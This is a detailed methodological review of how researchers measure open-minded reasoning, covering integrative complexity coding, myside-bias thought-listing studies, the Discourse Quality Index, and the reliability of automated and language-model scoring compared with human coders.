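The practice paragraphs contain many misleading cues like this. In one, the word "also" suggests a second feature that the writer never names. In another, the writer says there is no other way but still scores a 2 for conceding elsewhere that a solution may not be perfect. A sequence of events, such as "I was ill and now I am well", does not count as differentiation, though it can look like it. Mutual influence counts as integration, but one-way cause and effect does not.

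Hedges are especially hard to score. *Integrative and syntactic complexity's role in decision-making under uncertainty* gives "I chose the blue ball because it seems like the safest choice" as its example of a score of 1. Yet one of the practice paragraphs gets a 2 because "may well replace" shows some tolerance for ambiguity. A coder trained on that paragraph might also give the blue ball sentence a 2, and a one-point difference matters because most people score between 1 and 3.

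Counting words is a poor substitute for reading because the coder has to work out how a word is used in its sentence. Suedfeld and colleagues similarly conclude that mechanical measures of writing style cannot replace complexity scoring.

### Training coders

The University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* (2005) explains how to learn scoring without attending a workshop. Trainees read an introductory chapter and the manual, then score the practice sets one at a time, checking their answers after each. They may practise in groups but must take the final test alone. One version of the test, the university's *Integrative Complexity Scoring Test*, has thirty passages, including a legal argument about appeals, a student's complaint about the civil code and a verse of a Joni Mitchell song. To qualify, trainees must reach the usual .85 agreement with the recorded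 scores. Those who fall short can practise more and take a second test.

Qualified coders should still check their agreement in each study, because a coder who scores old letters well may struggle with chatbot transcripts. Tetlock's three coders scored the parliamentary interviews with a mean correlation of .84 and settled their differences by discussion.

A correlation of .85 is high for such a subtle judgement, but it still means that one coder's scores account for only about 72% of the variation in another's. Even the answer key is uncertain in places. One practice paragraph was scored 3 for years, but became "3 or 4" after people at a workshop in May 2000 decided that its last sentence hinted at an overarching idea. Another is "4 or 5" because experts disagree about what its writer meant. A one-point difference between two people who wrote one short answer each therefore means very little.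 Such random disagreement matters much less when researchers compare the averages of two large groups.

### Why the score ignores truth

Coders of integrative complexity ignore whether claims are true, for much the same reason that coders of argument repertoire don't weight reasons by strength. If they scored truth, a study comparing socialists with conservatives would partly measure the coders' own politics. They would also have to check every claim, which would often be impossible for a speech by a sixteenth-century monarch.

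Tetlock points out that Karl Marx and Adam Smith both argued in highly complex ways for opposite economic systems. Scoring complexity separately from correctness lets researchers test whether complex thinkers judge better, which they couldn't do if coders had already counted good judgement towards the score.

The separation is imperfect in practice. Suedfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a coder's knowledge of the history behind a text and reaction to its ideas may influence the score. The laboratory also warns trainees that if they find a qualification in a paragraph that opens with "There is no doubt", they should check whether they supplied it themselves. A coder who drives to the shops every day could easily add a qualification to answer A in this way.

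### Two ways to be complex

A person can show differentiation by recognising either more than one perspective or more than one dimension within a single perspective, and both count equally. Conway and colleagues separated these two routes in *Two ways to be complex and why they matter* (2008) and developed a measure for each. Dialectical complexity comes from tension between competing perspectives, while elaborative complexity comes from developing one perspective in a complex way.

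Here is a fourth invented answer about the main street.

> Answer D: "Yes, close it, and ignore the drivers. Cars are dangerous, and they put people off walking. Each problem makes the other worse, because drivers go faster when fewer people walk, and fewer people dare to walk when drivers go faster. Closing the street would end both problems."

This resident distinguishes two harms and explains how each makes the other worse. The answer scores a 5 for describing this mutual influence, the same as answer C. But everything in it supports closing the street, and it mentions the other side only to say it should be ignored.

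| Answer | Own reasons + opposing reasons | Integrative complexity | Main source of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 0 | 1 | none |
| B | 2 + 2 | 3 | dialectical |
| C | 2 + 2 | 5 | dialectical |
| D | 2 + 0 | 5 | elaborative |

One practice paragraph with an official score of 5 mainly contrasts the imperialists' ineptitude with the revolutionaries' determination, and both points favour the revolution. The score is correct under the rules because the writer connects two distinct dimensions, but few readers would take it as evidence that the writer had considered the imperialists' side fairly.

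A high total score is therefore weak evidence of open-mindedness, because a clever person with strong myside bias can build an intricate case for one side. This is a particular concern with reflection aids. A chatbot that helped people elaborate their existing opinions could raise their integrative complexity as much as one that introduced them to their opponents' best arguments. Researchers who want to measure open-mindedness should report dialectical complexity separately. A count of opposing reasons would also help, since it distinguishes C from D.

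### When values conflict

Low scores are also ambiguous, because complexity depends partly on whether an issue puts a person's own values in conflict. In Tetlock's interviews, moderate socialists scored highest, followed by moderate conservatives, and the extremes of both left and right scored lowest. Tetlock argues that moderate socialists care about both freedom and equality, which often conflict, so they have to find a way to reconcile them. People who care much more about one of these values can settle a question by appealing to that value.

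If this is right, the same people should reason more or less complexly as the issue changes. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock describe a 1986 laboratory study that supports this. Participants said whether they would pay higher taxes for various purposes. Moderate liberals, who valued both equality and their own prosperity, reasoned most complexly about taxes to help the poor. Moderate conservatives, who valued both national defence and their own prosperity, reasoned most complexly about taxes for defence. A researcher who asked only one of these questions could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which group thinks more complexly.

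A person's role matters in a similar way. In British Columbia, the provincial government and a panel of scientists it had appointed had to work out a policy for an old-growth forest, while environmental activists and timber companies pressed them from opposite sides. The government and its scientists scored higher than either group of advocates. They may have been more open-minded, but their job also required them to find a policy both sides could accept.

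The same difficulty arises with citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy and make recommendations. *Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* compares how Ireland's Citizens' Assembly and a parliamentary committee discussed abortion. The researchers used cognitive complexity, which Suedfeld and colleagues describe as one of the concepts most closely related to integrative complexity. They expected good deliberation to make discussion "deeper", with more multi-faceted arguments, and "wider", with a more accommodating view of the issue. They expected stronger effects in the assembly, where the atmosphere was less polarised. Members of the assembly did show a deeper grasp of the subject.

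This is encouraging for those who want ordinary citizens to deliberate on hard questions. But people were not randomly assigned to the assembly or the committee, and the two groups had different jobs. Politicians on a committee answer to a party and voters, while assembly members are free to say "I'm not sure". The assembly members may have learned to think in a more complex way, or the setting may have let them express complexity they already had. Greater depth could also come without greater width, from developing one position more fully, as in answer D, so it does not by itself show that the members had become more receptive to the other side.

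## How is attention to opposing views measured?

A complex answer can still give opponents no serious hearing, so some researchers look directly at what people do with opposing views. A writer can do at least five things with one. Suppose a resident wants to close the main street to cars, and others object that the shops will lose trade. The resident could:

- mention the objection: "Some people are worried about the shops."
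- state it fairly, in words its supporters would accept: "Shops that sell heavy goods depend on customers who drive."
- concede a point: "Some of those shops probably will lose money."
- rebut it: "But most people who shop here already come on foot."
- let it change the conclusion or its limits: "So we should keep the north end open to cars."

This list is not a ranking, because rebutting an objection that rests on a mistake is better than conceding it. A person can also do one of these things well and another badly, for example by rebutting an objection they have stated unfairly.

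Answer B mentions two objections, about business from drivers and access for disabled people. It states both fairly and seems to concede them, since the resident presents them as real concerns. But it doesn't respond to them, and still concludes "Yes, close it". Answer C also partly rebuts the objections by arguing that they matter less after ten in the morning, and it limits the closure to those hours.

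### Listing thoughts

Much of the research on myside bias uses thought-listing tasks, in which people write down whatever occurs to them about an issue and judges count the points for each side. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports twelve such experiments, probably from the 1980s, since one issue was a nuclear freeze. Participants gave a snap answer to a yes-or-no question and rated their confidence in it. They then wrote down all their thoughts, including any that might not count in the end. In earlier studies, the researchers avoided the word "argument" because it might make people defensive.

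Like the town's open question, this task measures habit more than ability, and most participants hardly mentioned the other side. At the start of their course, 41 first-year law students gave an average of 4.1 arguments for their own side and 0.9 for the other. Neither figure had changed significantly a year later. Thirty-three high-school students in a debate class gained one argument for their own side over the year and none for the other, although debaters have to be ready to argue either side. Opposing arguments increased more in a four-week course designed by the researchers, which taught 37 high-school students about myside bias and had them practise finding reasons against their own position. Their average number of opposing arguments rose from 1.2 to 2.3.

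### Intelligence and the other side

Perkins, Farady and Bushey reported in a 1991 chapter that intelligence is much less closely related to the number of opposing arguments people give than to the total number. The 2019 paper gives figures for 99 college, law and education students who took a short vocabulary-based intelligence test. Their scores correlated at .37 with the number of arguments for their own side and at −.08 with the number for the other side. The scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in the first number and almost none in the second. Among 36 high-school students, neither correlation was significant.

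The more intelligent students gave more arguments for their own side than the others did, but not noticeably fewer opposing arguments. Perkins concludes that more intelligent people were somewhat more biased, which is true if bias means the gap between the two counts. The study may also have missed a relationship between intelligence and the number of opposing arguments, because people averaged only about one each, which left little variation for intelligence to explain.

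Another experiment more clearly separates the ability to think of opposing arguments from the habit of doing so. Twenty high-school students first spent up to fifteen minutes listing their thoughts on an issue, and averaged 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. An interviewer then pressed them for more on each side, using general questions that gave no information about the issue. The students added an average of 3.8 arguments for their own side and 4.9 for the other. The gain in opposing arguments was very large, at 4.4 times the standard deviation of the original counts. When the students later picked the two strongest opposing arguments, an average of 1.55 of the two had come up only after the interviewer pressed them, so the points missing from their first lists were not all trivial. Only three of the twenty students changed their position.

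These students could clearly have given far more opposing arguments than they first did. Intelligence correlated −.18 with the number of opposing arguments they gave before the questions and .40 with the number they gave afterward. Neither correlation is significant with twenty people, but the pattern would make sense if intelligence helps people find opposing arguments once something prompts them to look.

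Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, asked 112 undergraduates to write arguments for and against positions on three issues, including whether students should pay the full cost of their education. The students still gave more arguments for their own side. The size of this bias was unrelated to their cognitive ability, but it was smaller among those with more years of university education. That could be an effect of education, but students who stay at university longer may also differ in other ways.

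In 2007 Stanovich and West tested the same idea by comparing the beliefs of people with different personal stakes, such as smokers and non-smokers judging the dangers of second-hand smoke, rather than by counting arguments. In eight comparisons involving 1,484 university students, they found very little evidence that people of higher ability were less biased. All these studies relied heavily on students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population, which tends to weaken correlations. Still, the studies give little reason to expect clever people to consider the other side unprompted.

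How much people consider the other side also depends on what is at stake. Perkins recruited 39 adults who were facing a major decision, such as one about a job or a marriage. On average, they gave 4.7 arguments for the option they favoured and 4.0 against it. On the nuclear freeze, the same people gave 2.5 arguments for their position and 1.4 against it. Some balance was to be expected on the personal decisions, because people had chosen ones they found difficult. But the result shows that people who neglect opposing arguments on a political question may consider them carefully when they have to live with the outcome. A thought-listing score on one public issue is therefore weak evidence of how someone thinks in general.

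### What people think a good argument is

People may also leave out the other side because they believe it weakens their case. *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation* (Wolfe and Britt, 2008) cites research from the 1990s in which the psychologist Jonathan Baron found that many people consider one-sided arguments better than two-sided ones. Residents who expect readers to judge them this way have a reason to write answer A even if they have thought of everything in answer B.

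Wolfe and Britt asked 86 students to write essays for or against a two-year mathematics requirement at their university, and later asked them what a good argument is. Students who said a good argument is one proved by facts were more likely to leave out the other side. In a second experiment, 84 students read a short text that challenged this view. Those who were already good at argument then neglected the other side less often, but those who were poor at argument neglected it more often, so explaining a better standard evidently doesn't guarantee that people can apply it.

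People who agree that they should consider opposing views may not do so. Baron (2021) describes actively open-minded thinking as a set of standards for how to think, and researchers usually measure it by asking people whether they accept those standards. One questionnaire item, for example, is that people should always take into account evidence against their beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that such questionnaires predict performance on many reasoning tasks but do not predict who avoids myside bias. They call this a paradox because the questionnaires are largely about avoiding that bias. If researchers only ask people after they use a chatbot whether they value opposing views, they could therefore miss whether those people considered any.

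Wolfe and Britt also question whether giving more reasons for one's own side is a bias. Someone deciding what to think about a policy should examine its good and bad consequences, whatever their first impression. But a person writing a persuasive essay has presumably already decided, so it is reasonable for them to give more and better reasons for their conclusion. Wolfe and Britt therefore count an essay as biased only if it leaves out the other side entirely. By this standard, half to two thirds of the students in their earlier research were biased, while the vast majority of 35 published essays were not. The published writers usually brought up the other side to rebut it, however, so a writer can avoid this kind of bias without much sympathy for their opponents.

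### Scoring a debate

The Discourse Quality Index scores how speakers treat opposing views separately from how they justify their own. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) bases the index on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people should settle public questions by giving each other reasons that everyone affected could accept. Coders pick out the parts of each speech in a debate that say what should or should not be done, and score them on seven dimensions.

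| Dimension | What coders record | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Whether the speaker can speak without disruptive interruptions | 0–1 |
| Level of justification | How completely the speaker's reasons support the proposal | 0–3 |
| Content of justification | Whether the speaker appeals to group interests or the common good | 0–2 |
| Respect toward groups | Attitude to the people a policy would help | 0–2 |
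| Respect toward demands | Attitude to other speakers' proposals | 0–2 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | Treatment of objections to the speaker's own position | 0–3 |
| Constructive politics | Whether the speaker tries to find a compromise | 0–2 |

The level of justification is scored from 0 to 3. A proposal gets a 0 if the speaker gives no reason for it, and a 1 if the speaker gives a reason without connecting it to the proposal or offers only an illustration, such as "Close the street. My aunt was nearly run over." One complete connection gets a 2, as in "Close the street, because children walk along it to school and the cars put them at risk." Two complete justifications get a 3. The connection can be implicit if the coder is confident that everyone in the debate understands it. A generous coder could therefore give answer A a 3, since closing a street to cars obviously removes both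 their danger and their noise, while a strict coder might give it a 1.

Coders score respect toward counterarguments only when someone has raised an objection or the speaker anticipates one. A speaker who ignores the objection gets a 0. One who acknowledges it but says something negative about it, or about the people who hold it, gets a 1. One who acknowledges it neutrally gets a 2. A speaker who explicitly values the objection gets a 3, even if they also criticise it.

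These codes measure courtesy toward objections better than the quality of the reply. Steenbergen and colleagues illustrate them with a debate on women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. One member got a 2 for saying "I hear what the hon. Lady says". A minister got a 3 for replying that a colleague had raised an important issue, which was being discussed with actuaries as part of a pensions review. Neither had to answer the objection to earn these scores. Someone who explained precisely why an objection was mistaken, without praising it, would probably get a 1, the same as someone who insulted the person raising it.

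In Steenbergen and colleagues' study of a debate, two coders agreed on 91.5% of their judgements. For respect toward counterarguments they agreed 89.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.56 because counterarguments were rare. Both coders thought the code applied in only five of the 56 speeches. When the researchers combined dimensions into an index for all 56, they had to leave out respect for counterarguments, so the total contained no information about how speakers treated objections. When researchers report only a total Discourse Quality Index (DQI) score, it is hard to tell whether respect for counterarguments contributed to it. Bächtiger and Lindell also point out that researchers have not established thresholds for high and low quality, so it is hard to say how high a total needs to be.

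### Public speech and private thought

The DQI was designed for speech addressed to other people, which is a poor guide to what the speaker privately thinks. A member of Parliament, for example, may call an objection important without intending to consider it. Habermas required speakers to be sincere, but Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of the index because coders cannot observe a person's true preferences. They also warn that institutions often have rules of politeness, so polite speech there is weak evidence of real respect.

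The measure can also miss real attention. A person who listens in silence and changes their mind gets no score. Coders skip clarifying questions because these questions contain no proposal, although asking an opponent what they mean can be one of the best signs of attention.

Other settings require changes to the scheme. For their online groups, Li and colleagues replaced the measure of participation with one of engagement in the conversation, and had a language model score each message. Text chat has fewer rules of politeness than Parliament, but people are still addressing others and may be more courteous or more stubborn than they would be alone.

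### What coders can record about B and C

With the DQI alongside the two earlier measures, it is possible to compare how coders using each would record the five treatments.

| Treatment of the opposing view | Argument repertoire | Integrative complexity | DQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention it | One point per relevant reason | No credit if the writer only dismisses it | At least 1 for respect toward counterarguments |
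| State it fairly | Not recorded | Partly, since the writer must treat it as legitimate | Not recorded directly |
| Concede a point | Not recorded | Usually counts as differentiation | 3 if the speaker explicitly values the objection |
| Rebut it | Not recorded | Not recorded as such | Often 1 |
| Let it change the conclusion | Not recorded | Counts as integration if the writer explains the connection | 2 for constructive politics if it produces a relevant compromise |

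Like integrative complexity, the DQI can distinguish B from C. If the residents gave their answers at a town meeting, both would probably get a 2 or 3 for respect toward counterarguments. But for constructive politics, B would get a 0 and C a 2, because closing the street after ten is a compromise on the question under discussion. A resident who proposed closing it only on Sundays, without saying why, could also get a 2 for constructive politics but wouldn't get a 5 for integrative complexity.

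Some researchers add a simpler code. *Help Me Reflect* (Yeo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) measured argument repertoire together with "constructiveness", which depends on whether an opinion is one-sided. This separates A from B, but it may not separate B from C, since both mention the other side. None of these measures shows whether the objections changed the mind of the resident who wrote C, who may have favoured ten o'clock from the start.

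### When the evidence is lopsided

An answer that is more two-sided by these measures isn't always better. The philosopher Peter Suber advises students in *The One-Sidedness Fallacy* to "cultivate two-sidedness in your thinking about any issue". This is sensible advice about thinking, since people can't know that the evidence favours one side until they have looked at the other. But their answers don't have to give both sides similar weight.

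Consider three invented answers to the question "Does smoking cause lung cancer?"

> Answer E: "Yes. Smokers get it far more often than other people, the risk rises with the number of cigarettes, and it falls after they quit."

> Answer F: "Perhaps. Smokers get it more often, and heavy smokers most of all. But many smokers never get it, and some people who never smoked do. There's truth on both sides."

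> Answer G: "Yes. Smokers get it far more often than other people, the risk rises with the number of cigarettes, and it falls after they quit. Many smokers never get it, but that's what you'd expect from something that raises the risk without making the disease certain."

F gives two reasons on each side and would probably get a 3 for integrative complexity, while E gives three reasons on one side and would get a 1. Yet E is the better answer, because F treats two true facts as evidence against a conclusion they don't contradict. This is false balance, which means presenting two sides as similarly well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. G is better than both because it states the objection fairly, concedes the fact behind it and explains why it fails, while rightly keeping the conclusion unchanged. Even so, G has a lower share of opposing reasons than F. It might also get a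 lower score for integrative complexity, because the writer doesn't accept the opposing view as legitimate.

Someone who lists almost no arguments for the other side may just know the evidence, as on whether smoking causes cancer. Perkins avoided this problem by choosing issues with substantial arguments on both sides that people could find using everyday knowledge, so a one-sided list showed that the person had missed something.

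For Stanovich and Toplak, one habit of rational thinking is matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence, which sometimes means firmly rejecting one side. PsyPost's *Actively open minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* describes a study that fits this view. People who scored high on open-minded thinking tended to reject debunked conspiracy theories while remaining open to real government conspiracies. Giving every theory equal credit would have made them less accurate.

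When the evidence on an issue strongly favors one side, a better test is whether people know the strongest objection and can say accurately why it fails. But then coders have to judge the evidence, which the designers of these measures mostly tried to avoid, and the coders may disagree about which issues are so one-sided. For many public questions, the evidence also settles only part of the issue. Traffic counts might show beyond reasonable doubt that closing the main street would prevent accidents, but residents could still reasonably disagree about how much trade the shops should lose to prevent them.

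## Can computers score the reasoning reliably?

All of these measures require someone to read every text, which limits how much a study can include. Coders of integrative complexity need long training, and a second coder must score at least some of the material to check agreement. Researchers therefore often score only a sample. Conway, Conway and Houck (2020) recall a study of American presidents' State of the Union speeches in which coders scored 679 paragraphs, less than 4% of the text.

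Online discussions are harder still, because they produce so many messages. The groups in the chatbot experiment by Li and colleagues sent 10,486 messages. At one minute per message, one coder would need about 175 hours to score them on the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), and a second coder would need the same amount of time. Smaller experiments would take less time to score but would be more likely to miss a small effect.

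### Scoring from words and phrases

*Automated Integrative Complexity* (Conway, Conway and colleagues, 2014) introduced AutoIC, a program that estimates integrative complexity from vocabulary. To build it, experienced coders listed words and phrases that tend to accompany complex or simple reasoning, then added synonyms, for a total of more than 3,500 entries.

AutoIC splits a text into paragraphs of equal size and starts each one at a score of 1. It adds points for phrases on the list, and more for those that signal complexity more reliably. "On the other hand" adds two, because people rarely write it without distinguishing two views. As in human scoring, differentiation alone can't raise a paragraph above 3; a higher score requires phrases that signal integration, such as "proportional to" or "integrated with". The University of Montana's *Automated Integrative Complexity* page also offers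 separate scores for dialectical and elaborative complexity.

AutoIC can't detect how a writer is using a phrase. It would probably give a 3 to the resident who wrote "on the other hand" only to insult the other side, though that answer should get a 1. Answer C, which should get a 5, could score too low because it connects its ideas with ordinary words such as "though" and "so", which AutoIC may not count as signs of integration.

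AutoIC reached an alpha of .72 on the official test for human coders. Alpha measures consistency, and with two scorers it is usually higher than the correlation between them. If the two scorers here were AutoIC and the answer key, an alpha of .72 corresponds to a correlation of about .56, well below the .85 that people need to qualify. Across nine collections of texts with more than 1,300 paragraphs, AutoIC's average correlation with human scores was .46, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in them. Conway and colleagues called the overlap "only modest" and thought human scoring was still useful. But AutoIC did much better than a general measure of complex language that some researchers had used instead, which correlated with expert scores at only .14.

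When researchers compare whole documents instead of single paragraphs, the correlation rises to .82, because random errors in different paragraphs partly cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove errors that affect one condition more than another. If a chatbot often wrote "on the other hand" and its users picked up the phrase, AutoIC would overestimate the complexity of their writing.

### When a program and a coder disagree

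Correlating a program's scores with human scores treats the human scores as correct. Tetlock, Metz and colleagues (2014) questioned this in *Integrative Complexity Coding Raises Integratively Complex Issues*, a reply to the AutoIC paper. When a coder gives a paragraph a 2 and the program gives it a 4, researchers need a way to decide which is wrong. The coder might have missed something, and even some of the laboratory's official scores are uncertain.

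Tetlock and colleagues also asked how far better programs could reduce overestimates and underestimates at the same time. This is difficult with a word list. Removing "on the other hand" from the list would correct the insulting resident's score, but it would also lower the scores of people who use the phrase sincerely. The researchers thought further progress would require sharper definitions of the types of differentiation and integration, and clearer guidelines for taking context into account. One of them, Suedfeld, had helped develop the human scoring.

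Conway and colleagues answered mainly with more evidence in a 2020 paper. In one test, AutoIC gave fourteen famous works of philosophy an average score of 2.60, compared with 2.10 for State of the Union speeches and 1.96 for short essays by members of the public. The researchers deliberately chose an easy comparison, so passing it is only weak evidence that AutoIC works, though failing would have counted heavily against it. Philosophers use more formal vocabulary than most people, so a program that simply rewarded formal words might also have passed.

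Conway and colleagues' attempts to repeat earlier findings are more informative. Human coders had found that counselling sessions with smokers who went on to quit were less complex than sessions with those who tried and failed. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations when coders scored the 1,100 paragraphs and 0.77 when AutoIC scored them. AutoIC also confirmed that presidents' speeches become less complex over their first term, but the drop was only 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 in the hand-scored sample. It did not reproduce a link that coders had found between this pattern and winning re-election. Conway and colleagues couldn't tell whether AutoIC had missed a subtle effect or the original result, which was based on less than 4% of the text, was due to chance. Tetlock and colleagues had raised the same problem about the scoring of individual paragraphs.

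### Learning from scored examples

Researchers can let a program learn from texts that people have already scored, instead of programming it to award points for each phrase. Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, trained one on 639 such texts. Its inputs were which key terms appeared in each text and what share of the words were nouns, adjectives and so on. They included grammar because integrative complexity is about structure, not content. They recorded whether a term appeared, not how often, to avoid rewarding length.

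Robertson and colleagues then gave their program the thirty passages of the official coder test. It scored sixteen correctly, and AutoIC scored thirteen. They summarise the results with F1, which is high when a program finds most of the passages at each score and rarely gives that score to others. Their program's F1 is .46 in the text and .49 in a table, and AutoIC's is .40. They describe this as an improvement of almost 25%, but their program scored only three more passages correctly. They also rounded AutoIC's fractional scores down, so a 2.9 became a 2. AutoIC did better on another measure because its wrong scores were closer to the right ones.

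Neither program correctly scored any of the five passages above 4, and the new one never predicted a score that high. The training data contained very few high-scoring passages. In a reflection aid, a program that can't recognise a 5 would miss much of the difference between answers B and C.

Conway and colleagues later compared the two programs on works of philosophy and Donald Trump's contributions to the 2016 presidential debates. AutoIC gave the philosophy a higher score in all 153 comparisons, while the program by Robertson and colleagues did so in 51. The latter program gave every philosophical text a score of 3, and ties counted as failures, so the comparison exaggerates how badly it did.

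### Language models as coders

Researchers can also score a text by putting it in a prompt with the scoring rules and asking a language model for a score. This requires neither a word list nor hundreds of scored examples. Because the model processes the whole passage, it has a much better chance of detecting when "on the other hand" introduces an insult.

Li and colleagues used a typical procedure. For each message, the prompt contained the policy under discussion, everything the group had written so far and a definition of every DQI code. Google's gemma-4-31b-it first classified the message as relevant or irrelevant to the policy, then gave each relevant message seven scores, with a one-sentence reason for each score. Since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the researchers ran it three times on every message. They settled relevance by majority vote, averaged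 the three scores on each dimension, rounded the averages and added them up.

Repeating the procedure reduces random variation but can't correct a problem in the scoring rules. In the original DQI, coders don't score respect toward counterarguments when there are none. Li and colleagues instead told the model to give a 0 whenever a message mentioned no counterarguments, even if nobody had raised any. Even a model that follows this rule perfectly will therefore tend to give people in a group where everyone agrees the same low score as people who ignore their opponents.

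Language models also make it practical to score many more features. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for sixty patterns of reasoning in 55,463 explanations that people had written for their forecasts. The model made these 3.3 million judgements for about $400. A person who took ten seconds over each would need more than four years of full-time work.

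### How far do models agree?

Karvetski and colleagues then had a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the same explanations. For each pattern, both models gave a 0 for no evidence, a 1 for some evidence or a 2 for clear evidence. Their overall agreement was moderate, with a kappa of .59. Kappa was above .60 for some patterns, such as statistical reasoning, and below .20 for others. A study that relied on a pattern with low agreement could reach a different conclusion if it used a different model.

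The prompt also affected the scores. When the researchers shuffled the patterns or changed the format of the answer, at least 82% of GPT-4o's scores stayed the same. But in a test on 500 explanations, when they scored each pattern in a separate prompt, only 59.6% of GPT-4o's scores stayed the same, and 75.0% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Gemini model. In the most extreme case, when a prompt asked GPT-4o only about a mismatch between the forecast and the explanation, the model gave 497 of the 500 explanations the top score. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that putting related patterns in the same prompt helps a model distinguish them.

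Two studies can use the same model and definition but produce scores that are not comparable because the rest of their prompts differ. Researchers should settle the whole prompt before they look at the results. Otherwise, they could unintentionally choose the version that favours their hypothesis.

Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, don't always agree well either. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, had six models apply the DQI to transcripts of 100 committee meetings in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, but works with any number of coders and treats large disagreements as worse than small ones. Alpha averaged .40 across the DQI's dimensions, but for level of justification it was .08, barely better than chance.

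The chatbot experiment had a very different result. Li and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score all their messages, and its scores for level of justification correlated with Gemma's at .82, the highest figure for any dimension. Part of the difference is statistical, because a correlation isn't affected by consistent differences in strictness. The tasks also differed. Gemma scored one chat message at a time, while the models in the Knesset study gave a single score to up to 1,500 words of Hebrew, in which several people might justify several proposals, some well and others badly. The six models in that study included a Gemma 4 of the same size as the one Li and colleagues used, so good results on one kind of text evidently don't guarantee good results on another.

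Shizgal and colleagues also show why agreement between models isn't enough. They had a language model write new codebooks after reading some of the Knesset transcripts. The six models agreed more when using these codebooks (alphas of .57 to .58), perhaps partly because they included categories such as procedural decorum, which are easier to judge than the quality of a justification. To check validity, the researchers compared the scores with another model's ratings of short exchanges as good or bad deliberation. They had first tested those ratings against human judgements. A codebook based on academic theory correlated most strongly with the ratings (.66), although its alpha was only .49. The codebook with the highest alpha tied for the lowest correlation (.59). These differences are small, but they don't suggest that the codebook with the highest agreement is also the most valid.

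In *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, Bosley (2025) tested language models on the DQI with worked examples in the prompt. According to Shizgal and colleagues, the models agreed about as well as human coders do.

Recent evidence on integrative complexity is less direct. Karvetski and colleagues included dialectical and elaborative reasoning among their sixty patterns, but they scored each from 0 to 2 instead of using the full 1-to-7 scale. Researchers could next test models on the thirty official passages. Because published passages and their scores may be in a model's training data, researchers would also need new passages that trained coders had scored privately.

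### Do the models agree with people?

Li and colleagues also compared Gemma with human raters. They took 108 messages from 36 discussions and had three people recruited online score each one using the same rules. The table shows how strongly Gemma's scores for individual messages correlated with its own scores in other runs, with Gemini's scores and with the median human scores.

| Dimension | Gemma's own runs | Gemma and Gemini | Gemma and people |
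|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | .85 | .59 | .57 |
| Level of justification | .91 | .82 | .74 |
| Content of justification | .73 | .42 | .31 |
| Respect toward groups | .76 | .32 | .05 |
| Respect toward demands | .87 | .67 | .61 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | .86 | .77 | .49 |
| Constructive politics | .87 | .77 | .63 |
| Total | .88 | .77 | .70 |

On every dimension, Gemma's scores agreed most closely with each other and least closely with the human raters' scores. The correlation of .70 for the total is respectable, but agreement differed greatly between dimensions. For respect toward groups, there was almost no correlation, even though Gemma and the human raters gave the same score to 73% of the messages. Most messages get the middle score on this dimension, and Gemma and the raters agreed on those but rarely on the rest. For respect toward counterarguments, which a reflection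 aid might well be expected to improve, they gave the same score to only 43% of the messages.

The low agreement may be partly due to the human raters. Their three-way agreement on whether a message was relevant had a kappa of only .55, while Gemma agreed with their majority decision at .74. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) also found that hired coders can do worse than language models. Low agreement with people recruited online is therefore hard to interpret, and trained coders would provide a better test.

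Even trained coders make mistakes, so researchers need a way to decide who is right when human coders and language models disagree about a text. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) describes a method in which an independent expert chooses between their answers without knowing which came from a person. This relies on one expert's judgement, but it doesn't assume that the human answer is correct. The method also addresses the first question that Tetlock and colleagues raised about AutoIC.

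Human checkers also need to score texts without seeing the model's answer first, because otherwise they may accept any label that seems plausible. In *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), researchers' labels agreed only moderately with a language model's when the researchers labelled texts independently. When they checked the model's labels instead, agreement rose dramatically and exceeded the agreement between the researchers themselves. They may have been accepting plausible labels, or they may have noticed good answers they would otherwise have missed.

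Researchers can save experts' limited time for difficult texts. In *Large language models as a substitute for human experts*, a human expert settled the cases in which repeated runs of GPT-4 disagreed, which improved accuracy. But this method misses any mistake that the model makes in every run, so the expert should also check some of the texts on which the runs agree.

### One model as aid and judge

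In the experiment by Li and colleagues, gemma-4-31b-it was both the reflection aid and the judge of the discussions that followed. The judge's prompt did not include each group's condition, so the model could not directly favour the people it had talked to. But the text itself could still introduce bias. After seven minutes with a chatbot, people may adopt some of its vocabulary or its way of setting out an argument, and a model may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. The model might also have an unusual standard for what counts as a complete justification. Its questions could then lead people to give reasons that meet that standard, which would raise their scores even if trained coders saw no improvement.

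Running the judge three times can't reveal such a bias, because every run would share it. The judge's average scores correlated with Gemini's at .88 across the 391 groups, but that doesn't rule out the bias either. In the trial, groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than groups that had watched a video, and the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.74 points. If this whole difference were a bonus from a biased judge, and an unbiased judge's scores differed only in leaving out the bonus, the two judges' scores would still correlate at about .99.

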